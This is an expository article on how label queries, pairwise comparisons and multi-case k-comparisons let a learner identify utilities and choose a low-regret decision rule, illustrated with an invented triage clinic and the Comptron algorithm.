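# Pairwise comparison queries and label queries for learning utilities and optimal decisions

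## Labels, comparisons and the decisions they inform

Label queries and pairwise comparison queries are two ways of asking a person for the information needed to make a good decision. A label query asks for the right answer in one case, such as whether a particular patient should see a doctor now, and a pairwise comparison query asks which of two things is better. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use the answers to build procedures that later decide or advise without consulting the person. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) mentions recommender systems, algorithms for kidney exchange, and the reward models that developers use to tune large language models. A reward model is a function, fitted to people's choices, that scores a language model's outputs.

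The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier to answer. Few people can reliably put a number on how good a decision is, and picking the better of two summaries of a text is much quicker than picking the best of fifty. But even a quick, correct answer may be irrelevant to the choice the learner has to make.

### A triage clinic

Suppose a walk-in clinic gets equal numbers of patients with sprained ankles, sore throats, and chest tightness that could be a heart attack. The clinic can see each patient now or let them wait. A tablet by the door sorts patients using only their pain scores, from 0 to 10.

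Each patient is a *case* x, a situation in which someone has to make a decision y. The *utility* u(x, y) is a number for how good decision y is in case x, on the scale of the person who answers the questions, here an experienced triage nurse. When a case has two possible decisions, the *utility gap* is the utility of the better one minus that of the worse one. The figures below are invented.

| Type of patient | Pain score | u(x, see now) | u(x, wait) | Utility gap |
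|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chest tightness | 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sore throat | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Seeing an ankle patient at once scores lower than letting them wait because it takes a doctor away from someone else. The learner, which is the algorithm or analyst that must set up the tablet, does not have this table and can only ask the nurse questions.

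A *decision rule* f assigns a decision to every case, and the *class of rules* F is the set from which the learner must choose. The tablet has only a pain score, so it can only apply a threshold. Patients who score at or above the threshold are seen now, and the others wait. For these three types of patient, the possible thresholds give four rules that make different decisions.

| Rule: see now if the pain score is at least | Wrong decision for | Expected utility | Regret |
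|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (nobody) | chest | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 (ankle) | chest, ankle | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 (ankle and chest) | ankle | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 (everybody) | ankle, throat | 0.77 | 0.03 |

*Expected utility* is the average utility that a rule earns over the cases as they arrive:

U(f) = E[u(x, f(x))]

For the threshold of 3 this gives (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80. *Regret*, which learning theorists also call excess risk, measures how far a rule falls short of the best one on offer:

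regret(f) = U(f\*) − U(f), where f\* is the rule in F with the highest expected utility.

The formula comes from *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021), whose setting fits the clinic best. ("Agnostic" means that the learner does not assume that F contains a rule that is right everywhere.) The formula compares each rule with the best one in F, so the threshold of 3 has zero regret even though it gets every ankle wrong. A rule that was right about all three types would score 0.90, but the tablet cannot run it. Regret measures lost utility rather than the number of mistakes. For example, the threshold of 0 makes twice as many wrong decisions as the threshold of 8 but has about a sixth of its regret.

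No pain threshold is right for all three types, because ankle injuries hurt more than chest injuries, so any threshold that admits the chest patient also admits the ankle patient. A class of rules is *misspecified* when none of its rules is right for every case. Real triage seems to have the same problem. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* (2025) cites an American and a Dutch body that recommend ceilings of 5% and 10% on undertriage, which means giving a seriously injured patient too low a priority. According to the paper, no inclusive trauma system in the world stays under those ceilings while keeping overtriage, the opposite error, at an acceptable rate.

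Undertriage and overtriage differ in how much harm they do. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) set limits in advance of under 5% for undertriage of urgent cases, under 15% for undertriage of non-urgent cases and under 30% for overtriage, because the clinical consequences differ with urgency. Limits like these roughly indicate utility gaps but do not measure them. The 5% limit also reflects a judgement that an assessment without a physical examination cannot eliminate undertriage of urgent cases.

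Expected utility adds up cases as if the value of one decision did not depend on the others. Bhatia and colleagues make this common assumption explicitly, but it holds only approximately in a waiting room with a single doctor.

### Questions one could put to the nurse

Five kinds of question will do most of the work.

| Kind of question | In words | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label query | "Should we see this patient with chest tightness now, or let her wait?" | a decision |
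| Rating query | "From 0 to 1, how good would it be to let her wait?" | a number |
| Within-case comparison | "For this patient, which is better: seeing her now or letting her wait?" | one of two decisions |
| Item comparison | "Which of these two patients looks healthier?" | one of two patients |
| k-comparison, with k = 2 | "One patient has chest tightness and another a sprained ankle. Which is better overall: seeing both now, or letting both wait?" | one of two lists of decisions |

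In the clinic example, the label query and the within-case comparison are the same question because there are only two decisions. With a third decision, such as calling an ambulance, they differ. The label identifies the best of the three but leaves the order of the other two open, whereas a full set of within-case comparisons gives the whole order and therefore the label. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as separate sources of answers. Its motivating example is text summarisation, where the decisions are possible summaries, which are too many to list, and an annotator can realistically judge only a couple at a time.

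Rating queries require the most from respondents and are probably the hardest to answer well. In the protocol *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), clinicians first score ten patients on a decimal version of a standard scale of physical status, then rank the same ten from the most urgent to those who can safely wait. The protocol describes the ranking as closer to what clinicians do in practice.

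Item comparisons do not involve decisions. For example, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden for *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (2015). They described two people in different states of health and asked which was healthier. The comparisons covered 255 health states.

The k-comparison is the least familiar of the five. Bhatia and colleagues define it as follows. The learner picks k cases x₁, …, xₖ and two lists of decisions for them, y₁, …, yₖ and y′₁, …, y′ₖ, and asks which total is larger:

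u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(xₖ, yₖ)  or  u(x₁, y′₁) + … + u(xₖ, y′ₖ)

With k = 1, this is a within-case comparison. The example in the table compares u(chest, now) + u(ankle, now) with u(chest, wait) + u(ankle, wait). These two lists of decisions are the ones that thresholds of 3 and 8 would produce for the two patients.

Health economists have long asked people questions close to a k-comparison. Haagsma and colleagues also asked respondents which of two health programmes had done more good: one that had saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, or one that had spared a larger number, from 1,500 to 10,000, a lifelong condition that is not fatal. If utilities add across people, this is a k-comparison in which the cases are all the people in both groups and each list of decisions helps only one group. In the person trade-off, respondents give a number instead of choosing between the programmes.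 In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025), respondents learned the health gain per patient in each of two programmes and how many patients the first one treated, and then stated how many the second would have to treat for the two to be equally good.

Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on utility elicitation, also lists questions about gambles, choices from a larger set, full rankings, and passive observation, where the learner only records what a person chose. Many labels in practice come from passive observation. For example, a clinic's records show what the nurse did with each patient, and they serve as labels on the assumption that she did what she thought best.

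### Two meanings of "label"

Bhatia and colleagues use "label" to mean the best decision in a case x, the y with the highest utility u(x, y). Yona and colleagues use the word the same way, but with a score for each possible class instead of a utility.

Another group of papers uses "label" to mean which of two classes an item belongs to. This group includes *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) and *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017). In Kane and colleagues' film example, a person answers a label query by saying whether they liked a film, and a comparison query by saying which of two films they preferred. Both answers depend on a single score f(x) for each item. The label shows whether the score is above or below zero, and the comparison shows which of two scores is higher. Xu and colleagues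 give a clinical example, in which assessing one patient precisely may take invasive tests, while judging which of two patients is worse off may be fairly easy.

The meaning of "comparison" therefore changes with the meaning of "label". One group of papers compares two decisions for the same patient, and the other compares two patients. Applying a result about one kind of comparison to the other requires an argument.

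In the clinic, the difference is between "urgent", which describes the patient, and "see now", which is an action. The two usually go together, but not always. A man with an advanced, incurable disease who has come for a repeat prescription is far less healthy than the woman with the sore throat, yet he may lose just as little by waiting. An item comparison about health is evidence about how ill the patients are, which is different from how much depends on the decision.

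Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, proposed terms for a field that had no agreed vocabulary. *Label ranking* orders the possible labels for each case. *Instance ranking* orders the cases, after training on cases that have grades (their example is submitted papers, graded from reject to accept). *Object ranking* also orders items, but learns from rankings or comparisons between them instead of grades.

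### Order and size

Answers can also be ordinal or cardinal. An *ordinal* answer gives only an order, for instance that seeing a patient with chest tightness now is better than waiting. Any change to the utilities that keeps this order is equally consistent with the answer. A *cardinal* answer gives the sizes of differences, for instance that the chest patient loses three times as much from the wrong decision as the ankle patient does. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the ratios between differences unchanged, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does for temperatures. Expected utility is an average, so calculating it requires cardinal information.

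In their *ECAI 2012 Tutorial on Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier make a related distinction between assessing alternatives and comparing them. Assessing gives each alternative its own value, which may be a yes or no, a grade or a number, while comparing only orders them.

Whether a person gives a rating or a comparison does not determine whether the answer is cardinal or only ordinal. If a nurse rates two outcomes 0.9 and 0.8 but stretches the top of the scale and squeezes the bottom, the difference between the numbers means little. The answer to a k-comparison is a single word, but it is about a sum, so it carries some information about size. Haagsma and colleagues call their paired comparisons an ordinal method, yet they estimate cardinal values from the pooled answers, which requires a statistical model of how people err.

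### Who picks the questions, and how many

In *passive learning* the questions arrive at random. Ge and colleagues model them as pairs drawn independently from a distribution the learner does not know, each with a person's answer attached. A clinic learns passively if it takes last month's patients as they came and has the nurse answer questions about them. In *active learning* the learner picks each question and can base the choice on the answers so far, so it can skip questions whose answers it can already predict.

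Papers differ in how freely the learner can choose its queries. In the pool-based version that Kane and colleagues use, the learner chooses from a stock of real cases. Ge and colleagues let the active learner construct any pair it likes, including pairs that might never occur in practice. This gives the learner more power, but it is unclear whether a person can make sense of an invented patient.

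Theorists call the source of answers an *oracle*. In most applications the oracle is an idealised person who never tires and, in the simplest models, never errs. *Query complexity* is the number of questions a learner must ask the oracle to reach a stated accuracy, usually with a stated probability, since the cases the learner sees may be unrepresentative. Yona and colleagues, for example, require an error of at most ε with probability at least 7/8. The number of cases the learner looks at is counted separately and can be much larger, because patient records are easier to obtain than the nurse's time.

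Comparing query counts across papers requires some care. Xu and colleagues add labels and comparisons together, so a label that requires an invasive test counts as much as a comparison made by glancing at two patients, although they also report the number of labels separately. A k-comparison over forty patients also counts as one question. The measure of accuracy varies too. It may be a low rate of wrong decisions, low regret, good prediction of the person's next answer or, as in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024), finding the option the person likes best.

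### Three questions about the answers

Suppose the nurse answers every possible label query without mistakes. Whether the clinic can then set its threshold is a problem of *identification*. A type of query identifies a quantity if the answers to all queries of that type leave only one possible value for it. The quantity may be the whole table of utilities, the gaps, or the best rule in the class, and a type of query can identify one of these without identifying the others. As we show later, labels may not identify the best rule when the class is misspecified.

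When a type of query can identify what the learner needs, the number of queries required depends on whether the learner can choose them and on which kind of accuracy is the goal.

Models of these queries differ in how they treat wrong answers. The oracle of Bhatia and colleagues answers wrongly with some probability below one half, which may differ from question to question. Escamocher and colleagues use a single error rate for all questions, for instance one answer in ten. In random utility models, a person compares the true utilities plus random error, so mistakes are most common when two options are nearly tied. The number of extra questions needed to make up for mistakes depends a good deal on which of these models is closest to how the nurse actually errs.

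## What each kind of answer can identify

Suppose the triage nurse has answered every possible label query about the clinic's patients. She would have given the same answers if the wrong decision for a sprained ankle lowered utility by 0.95 instead of 0.3, since waiting would still be the better choice. But the best threshold would change from 3, which gets the ankles wrong, to 8, which gets the chest patients wrong and lowers utility by 0.9 for each.

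Two utility functions are *indistinguishable* under a kind of question if every question of that kind has the same answer under both. The two versions of the clinic's utilities are indistinguishable under label queries, so the learner cannot determine which threshold to use from any number of labels.

Whether this matters depends on the learner's task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for reward functions that score what an agent does over a series of steps. It groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a task if all the functions in a group give the same result for that task. Labels are sufficient for a learner that only has to name the best decision for each type of patient, but not for one that has to pick among the four thresholds.

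A choice between two rules f and f′ comes down to the sign of

U(f) − U(f′) = Σ p(x) · [u(x, f(x)) − u(x, f′(x))]

where p(x) is the share of cases that are of type x, and the sum runs over all types. Cases in which the two rules make the same decision contribute nothing. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one case has no effect either, because the constant cancels. So the learner needs differences in utility within each case, measured on a scale that all the cases share.

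| Kind of question | Changes to the utilities that leave every answer the same | What complete answers identify |
|---|---|---|
| Label query | Any change that keeps the best decision in each case | The best decision in each case |
| Within-case comparison | Stretching or squeezing the utilities of each case separately, as long as their order stays the same | A ranking of the decisions in each case |
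| 2-comparison, with two possible decisions | Any change that keeps the best decisions and the order of the gaps | The best decisions, and which cases have larger gaps |
| Comparison of whole decision rules, including randomised ones | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number, and adding a separate constant for each case | The ratios between all differences in utility |

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves the result in the last row. Its decision rules are language models, which assign a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Its utilities already include how often each case occurs. A learner therefore needs only the product of p(x) and the gaps to choose a rule, but must also know p(x) to recover the gaps themselves.

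Larger k-comparisons give partial information about the ratios between gaps. Bhatia and colleagues show that if the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger is between 1 − 1/k and 1, no k-comparison of those two cases can reveal where in that range it lies, even if the question repeats the cases. For example, with k = 10 and a larger gap of 0.9, the smaller gap could be anything from 0.81 to 0.9.

Comparing whole rules is hard for a person. Bhatia and colleagues point out that even a small image classification task may have a million images, so the person would have to weigh a million decisions at once. Summaries can make this manageable. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes transplantation policies by their scores on a handful of measures covering efficiency, equity and travel distance, and learns from people's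 choices between two such policies. However, those choices can only reflect differences in the scores.

### Three cases and one threshold

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate how labels fail with three equally common groups of cases and two decisions, G (green) and B (blue). The version below places the cases on a line and uses invented gaps.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best decision | G | B | G |
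| Utility gap | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each rule has one threshold, so its decision can change at most once along the line. The possible patterns are GGG, GGB, GBB, BBB, BBG and BGG. The correct decisions, GBG, change twice, so the class is misspecified.

Labels rule out half of the class. BBG is wrong only in x₁, so it beats BGG (wrong in x₁ and x₂) and BBB (wrong in x₁ and x₃) whatever the gaps are. GGG beats GGB for the same reason. The three remaining rules make one mistake each. The next table gives their *expected loss* (the average utility they lose compared with being right in every case) for the gaps above and two other sets of gaps that fit the same labels.

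| Rule | Wrong in | Loss with gaps 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Loss with gaps 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | Loss with gaps 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBB | x₃ | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.300 |
| BBG | x₁ | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| GGG | x₂ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.067 |

Each rule is the best in one of the three columns. A learner that counts mistakes has to guess between them, because each rule errs in one case in three. If x₁ made up 34% of cases and the others 33% each, the learner would do worse than guessing. It would reject BBG for making the most mistakes, although BBG would still lose the least utility (0.068, against 0.165 for GGG and 0.297 for GBB).

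Within-case comparisons cannot help here, since with two possible decisions they are only label queries in other words.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this, for any number of decisions. Suppose two rules differ in only two cases, and each rule is better in one of them. Two people agree on which decision is better in every case but disagree about which of the two cases matters more, so one prefers the first rule and the other prefers the second. Both people give the same answers to every within-case comparison, so any procedure that uses only those answers must pick the same rule for both and will be wrong for one of them.

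Two 2-comparisons are enough to single out BBG. GBB and BBG agree in x₂, so the learner can leave that case out and ask which total is larger:

u(x₁, G) + u(x₃, B)  or  u(x₁, B) + u(x₃, G)

Bhatia and colleagues use this same question in their example. The second total is larger by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so BBG beats GBB. BBG and GGG agree in x₃, so the other question is

u(x₁, B) + u(x₂, B)  or  u(x₁, G) + u(x₂, G)

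The first total is larger by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so BBG wins again. In the clinic, a single question is enough. Seeing both the chest patient and the ankle patient now is worth 1.5, and letting both wait is worth 0.9, so the threshold of 3 is better than the threshold of 8.

The learner never learns the values 0.7 and 0.3, but in this class the order of the gaps happens to be enough. If the only available rules were GBB and BGG, the learner would have to know whether the gap in x₃ exceeds the other two combined. This is true for gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 but false for gaps of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, even though the order is the same. To find out, the learner would have to ask a question about all three cases at once.

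Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the loss such ambiguity can cause. They consider all the utility functions that fit the answers, find each possible choice's worst loss under any of them, and make the choice whose worst loss is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the answers for the task. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the learner must commit to one rule, the labels in the example leave a possible regret of 1/3, because whichever rule the learner picks, its one mistake may fall in a case with a gap of nearly 1 while another rule's mistake loses almost nothing. After the two 2-comparisons, the possible regret is 0.

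### When there are more than two decisions

Within-case comparisons become useful once there is a third decision. Suppose the clinic can also put patients under observation, and that for the chest patient, being seen now is worth 1.0, observation 0.6, and waiting 0.1. Two rules treat everyone else identically, but one sends her to observation and the other leaves her waiting. Judged by her label ("see now"), each rule makes one mistake, so the label can't show which rule is better. Asking the nurse whether the chest patient is better off under observation or waiting does show this, whatever the gaps are for the other patients.

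More generally, a full set of within-case comparisons is enough to choose between two rules if one is at least as good as the other in every case. This is the Pareto principle of welfare economics, with cases in place of people. If each rule is better in some cases, the comparisons are not enough. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, a person can tell the learner that mistaking a stop sign for a post-box is worse than mistaking it for a red signal. If the learner can classify either the stop sign or the post-box correctly, but not both, it cannot use this comparison to decide which.

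Rankings also cannot show whether a compromise is worth making. Suppose two equally common cases both have the chest patient's utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. A rule that picks the second-best decision in both has a total utility of 1.2, while a rule that picks the best in one and the worst in the other has a total of 1.1. If the middle utility were 0.5, the rankings would be the same, but the first rule would total 1.0 and be worse than the second.

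Letting people decline to choose might add a little information. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced comparisons record decisive and undecided answers the same way. If the nurse could say "it makes no difference", the learner could infer that the gap is zero and ignore the case. But the same paper distinguishes people who are undecided because little is at stake from people who see weighty reasons on both sides. A single "can't decide" button would mix the two, and a learner that ignored every such case could discard some of the most serious ones.

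### Levels and differences

The learner needs comparisons of utility *differences* across cases, such as which patient loses more from the wrong decision. The nurse could also say whether a chest patient whom the clinic sees now ends up better off than an ankle patient who waits, but that compares *levels* of utility and is of no use to the learner.

Complete information about levels may not determine the order of the differences. For example, two equally common cases, A and B, could have either of the following sets of utilities.

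| | Case A, right / wrong decision | Gap in A | Case B, right / wrong decision | Gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second set | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, from highest to lowest: the right decision in A, the right decision in B, the wrong decision in A and the wrong decision in B. Asking which of two outcomes has the higher utility therefore gives the same answer under both sets. But a rule that can be right in only one of the two cases should be right in B under the first set and in A under the second.

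Welfare economists met this problem when adding up the welfare of different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Amartya Sen's classification of assumptions about welfare by which sets of numbers carry the same information. If only welfare levels are comparable between people, society can still follow *maximin*, which favours the option whose worst-off person fares best, but adding up welfare requires gains and losses to be comparable between people. The same holds when cases replace people. A maximin learner would choose to be right in B under both sets, because the worst outcome is then 0.5 instead of 0.1 or 0.2. Expected utility is a sum, so a learner that maximises it needs to compare differences.

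Item comparisons about health also compare levels, so even a perfect ranking of patients by health would not determine the order of their utility gaps.

Conversely, k-comparisons cannot identify differences in overall utility between cases. Every case appears in both lists, so raising all the utilities of one case by the same amount does not change the comparison. Even with complete answers to all k-comparisons, the learner could not determine whether chest patients or ankle patients fare better overall, but this information is not needed to choose a rule.

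Ratings identify the best rule only if a difference of 0.1 means the same amount for every patient. That condition would fail if the nurse rated each patient's options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With two decisions, every gap would then be exactly 1, and the ratings would give no more information than the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same situation for welfare, where each person's scale is meaningful but the scales of different people have no common unit.

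### When not knowing the utilities causes regret

Bhatia and colleagues work out how much regret comes from not knowing the utilities. Their learner estimates the gaps for a sample of cases and picks the rule that would do best on the sample if the estimates were correct. For two possible decisions they prove a bound that, in words, is

regret ≤ 2 × (sampling error) + 2 × (largest error in the estimated gaps) × (share of sampled cases that the best rule gets wrong)

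The sampling error is the largest difference, over all the rules in the class, between a rule's average utility in the sample and its true expected utility. It remains even if the learner knows every utility. The second term comes from not knowing the utilities. If some rule in the class is right in every sampled case, the share is zero and the term disappears, no matter how wrong the estimated gaps are. A rule that makes no mistakes is the best one whatever the gaps are, and the learner can find it by fitting the labels. Bhatia and colleagues write that within-case comparisons are insufficient in their setting, "unlike in the realizable setup", where the class contains a rule that is always right.

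So not knowing the utilities causes regret only if the class is misspecified, and even then not always. Suppose the clinic has already ruled out the threshold of 8, because a clinic that sees nobody immediately makes no sense. The threshold of 3 gets only the ankles wrong, and the thresholds of 5 and 0 both get the ankles and something else wrong. The labels then identify the threshold of 3 as the best, although no threshold is right for everyone. With two possible decisions, labels identify a best rule exactly when some rule makes only mistakes that every other rule makes too. Otherwise, whichever rule the learner picks, another rule is better under some gaps consistent with all the labels.

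Skalse and colleagues find a similar pattern for agents that may adopt any policy. Most kinds of data leave some ambiguity, but it does not prevent finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment. They single out error-free comparisons of different runs as the exception. These comparisons only rank the runs, which is not enough when chance affects the outcome and the agent has to weigh likely results against unlikely ones.

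### Would a richer class solve the problem?

If misspecification is the problem, enlarging the class until it contains a rule that is always right sometimes solves it. With two thresholds instead of one, the class in the three-case example includes GBG, and labels are enough to find it. The clinic's tablet could treat each pain score separately, so that patients with a 4 are seen now and those with a 2 or a 7 wait. Where this is easy, it is probably worth trying before asking a nurse to weigh patients against each other.

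But it only works if the tablet has enough information. Suppose patients with twisted wrists also start coming in with a pain score of 4, and they can safely wait. Then no rule based only on the pain score can be right for both them and the chest patients. The clinic has to see everyone with a 4 or let them all wait, and the right choice depends on how many patients of each kind there are and how much each loses from a wrong decision. Asking where it hurts would separate these two groups, but the same problem would remain for any patients who give identical answers and need different decisions.

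A richer class also needs more data, because the sampling error in the bound above depends on how varied the class's rules are. Bhatia and colleagues bound this error with Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how closely the rules' utilities can track random noise. If a class is rich enough to fit every label in a small sample, a rule learned from it can still do badly on new patients, and the learner may have replaced the regret from unknown utilities with regret from seeing too few cases.

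Some limits on the class have nothing to do with the learner's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum describe the set of language models that a developer can reach as limited by the network itself and by the need to stay close to the model that training started from. They followed 100 held-out examples through one training run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This fits their view that training improves some cases at the expense of others, but it does not prove that this tradeoff was unavoidable, since the training procedure may have missed a better reachable model.

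When a learning method fails to find a rule, the effect on the person relying on the result is much the same as if the rule had not been available. Skalse and colleagues make this point about reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error and often fails to find the best policy. They suggest that it may therefore be prudent to learn enough to rank all the policies correctly, not just to identify the best one.

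## Comparing decisions across several cases at once

One 2-comparison settled the choice between the clinic's two competing thresholds, but only because there were so few patient types and rules. With hundreds of different patients, the learner needs a systematic way to choose its questions. It also has to decide how many patients to include in each question, since larger questions give more information but are harder to answer.

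### From one case to whole rules

In a k-comparison, the learner asks which of two lists of decisions for up to k cases has the larger total utility. When each case has only two possible decisions, one list is right and the other is wrong wherever they differ. The first list therefore has the larger total utility exactly when the cases that only it gets right have a larger total utility gap than the cases that only the second list gets right. The same case may appear several times, which lets the learner find out about the ratios between gaps. For example, if deciding correctly for three identical sprained ankles matters less than deciding correctly for one chest patient, the ankle's gap is less than a third of the chest patient's.

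A larger k never gives less information, because the learner can pad a question with cases that get the same decision in both lists and so cancel out. Bhatia and colleagues call the extreme case the ∞-comparison, which asks which of two whole decision rules has the higher expected utility. They note that the choices between gambles in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility are a special case. A learner that can ask this question needs no estimates of utility, but the person answering has to compare the rules' expected utility themselves, taking into account how often each kind of case occurs.

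### Why a sample of cases is enough

Bhatia and colleagues let the utility function be any function with values between 0 and 1, so knowing the gaps for a hundred patients reveals nothing about the gap for the next one. No finite number of questions could reveal the utilities of every possible patient. The learner can still find a good rule, because it only needs the utilities of the cases in its sample.

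To see why, let Û(f) be the average true utility of rule f over the n sampled cases, f\* the best rule in the class, and f̂ the rule that the learner picks. Then

regret(f̂) = [U(f\*) − Û(f\*)] + [Û(f\*) − Û(f̂)] + [Û(f̂) − U(f̂)]

Each outer bracket compares one rule's average over the sample with its average over all cases. Neither can exceed the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows if the class of rules is not too rich. The rule has to work on new patients, and the estimated utilities don't cover them, but this doesn't matter because the estimates don't appear in these brackets.

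The estimates affect only the middle bracket, which is how much worse f̂ does than f\* on the sample. This bracket leads to the second term of the earlier bound, which is zero if the estimates are exact or if some rule is right in every sampled case. With more than two decisions, that term uses the share of sampled cases in which f̂ and the best rule for the sample decide differently, instead of the share of mistakes. Errors in the estimates therefore don't make the learned rule any worse if the learner still chooses the rule it would have chosen with the true utilities.

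### The Comptron algorithm

Bhatia and colleagues estimate the gaps with a method they call *Comptron*. It is a variant of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that adjusts its weights only when it predicts wrongly. It works as follows when there are two possible decisions and the oracle never errs.

1. The learner asks for the better decision in each sampled case.
2. It finds the case with the largest gap using 2-comparisons, by keeping the winner of each comparison and setting it against the next case.
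3. It measures every other gap as a fraction of the largest. Each estimate starts at 1, and the learner improves it by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the range in which the gap could lie.

For the bisection, the learner compares k/2 copies of a case with m copies of the case that has the largest gap. If the k/2 copies matter more in total, that case's gap is at least m/(k/2) times the largest gap. The learner chooses m so that this fraction falls in the middle of the remaining range, and makes log₂ k − 1 such comparisons for each case.

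Suppose the clinic also gets patients with earache, who can safely wait, and that seeing one of them immediately lowers utility by 0.27. This is 0.3 times the 0.9 gained by seeing a patient with chest tightness immediately. With k = 16, the learner asks the nurse whether it would be better for eight patients with earache and a varying number with chest tightness to all wait or all be seen now.

| Round | Patients (earache, chest) | Fraction tested | Total gaps (earache, chest) | Is waiting better? | Estimate afterwards |
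|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4 | 0.5 | 2.16, 3.60 | no | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 0.25 | 2.16, 1.80 | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8, 3 | 0.375 | 2.16, 2.70 | no | 0.375 |

The earache gap must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.375 of the largest gap. Comptron returns the upper end, 0.375, which is 0.075 too high. The error is guaranteed to be at most 2/k of the largest gap, here 2/16 or 0.125. The size of the largest gap, 0.9, remains unknown, but choosing a rule requires only the ratios.

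Comptron's estimates are also never too low, which helps limit the added regret from not knowing the utilities. Suppose the learner picks the rule whose mistakes have the smallest total estimated gap. That rule's true loss on the sample is no more than its estimated loss, which is no more than the best rule's estimated loss. The best rule's estimated loss exceeds its true loss by at most the largest estimation error for each case it gets wrong. The added regret is therefore at most the share of sampled cases that the best rule gets wrong, multiplied by a factor that is O(1/k), meaning that it shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k.

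The number of questions is O(n log k), so it grows slowly with k. The counts for a sample of 100 patients are as follows:

| k | Rounds of bisection | Total questions | Most patients in one question | Guaranteed error, as a share of the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 496 | 15 | 1/8 |
| 64 | 5 | 694 | 63 | 1/32 |
| 256 | 7 | 892 | 255 | 1/128 |

Increasing k from 16 to 256 less than doubles the number of questions, but makes the largest question seventeen times as large. Bhatia and colleagues also give a version for noisy answers, which repeats each question and takes the majority answer.

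Comptron can ask more questions than it needs to, because it estimates every gap before it considers any of the rules. In the original clinic, with one patient of each of the three types and k = 16, it asks eleven questions. It estimates the gaps as 1 for the chest patient, 0.375 for the ankle and 0.125 for the throat, and correctly chooses the threshold of 3. But a learner that had the labels and checked which thresholds could still be optimal would have needed only one more question.

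### Why the rate cannot be better than 1/k

In the worst case, no algorithm can do better with the same kind of question. Bhatia and colleagues prove this with an example that has only two cases, A and B, and a class in which every rule is right in one case and wrong in the other. They assume that the learner knows exactly how common each case is, so there is no sampling error.

Suppose k = 10. Out of every 61 patients, 30 are of type A, with a gap of 1, and 31 are of type B, with a gap of either 1 − 1/62 (about 0.984) or 1 − 2/31 (about 0.935). To tell these two values apart, the learner would have to compare a group of As with a group of Bs, with a ratio of As to Bs between 0.935 and 0.984. With at most ten patients, the largest ratio below 1 is 0.8, from four As and five Bs. Every 10-comparison therefore has the same answer under both values.

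The best rule differs between the two values, though. Being right about the As gains 30 per 61 patients, while being right about the Bs gains 30.5 if their gap is the larger value and 29 if it is the smaller. A learner that picks the rule for A may lose 0.5 per 61 patients, and one that picks the rule for B may lose 1. Picking the rule for A with probability 2/3 and the rule for B otherwise does a little better. The expected loss is then 1/3 per 61 patients under either value, or about 0.005 per patient.

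For other values of k, the example has 3k patients of type A and 3k + 1 of type B, and the gap for B falls short of 1 by either 1/(2(3k + 1)) or 2/(3k + 1). The amounts at stake stay the same while the number of patients grows as 6k + 1, so the unavoidable regret falls in proportion to 1/k, which is also the rate that Comptron achieves.

### When Comptron does worse than necessary

The example above is a worst case. In easier problems, Comptron can lose more utility than it would with different questions, because it compares every case with the one that has the largest gap. With k = 16, it cannot distinguish a gap one-eighth the size of the largest from a gap near zero.

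Bhatia and colleagues give an example of this. For k = 16, it has 24 patients. One has a gap of 1, one has a gap of 0.25, and the other 22 have minor complaints with a gap of 1/128 each. Each available rule is right about either the first two patients or the other 22. Being right about the first two gains 1.25, and being right about the other 22 gains about 0.17. But Comptron estimates the gaps at 1 and 0.375 for the first two patients, a total of 1.375, and at 0.125 for each of the other 22, a total of 2.75. The learner therefore picks the wrong rule and loses about 0.045 per patient.

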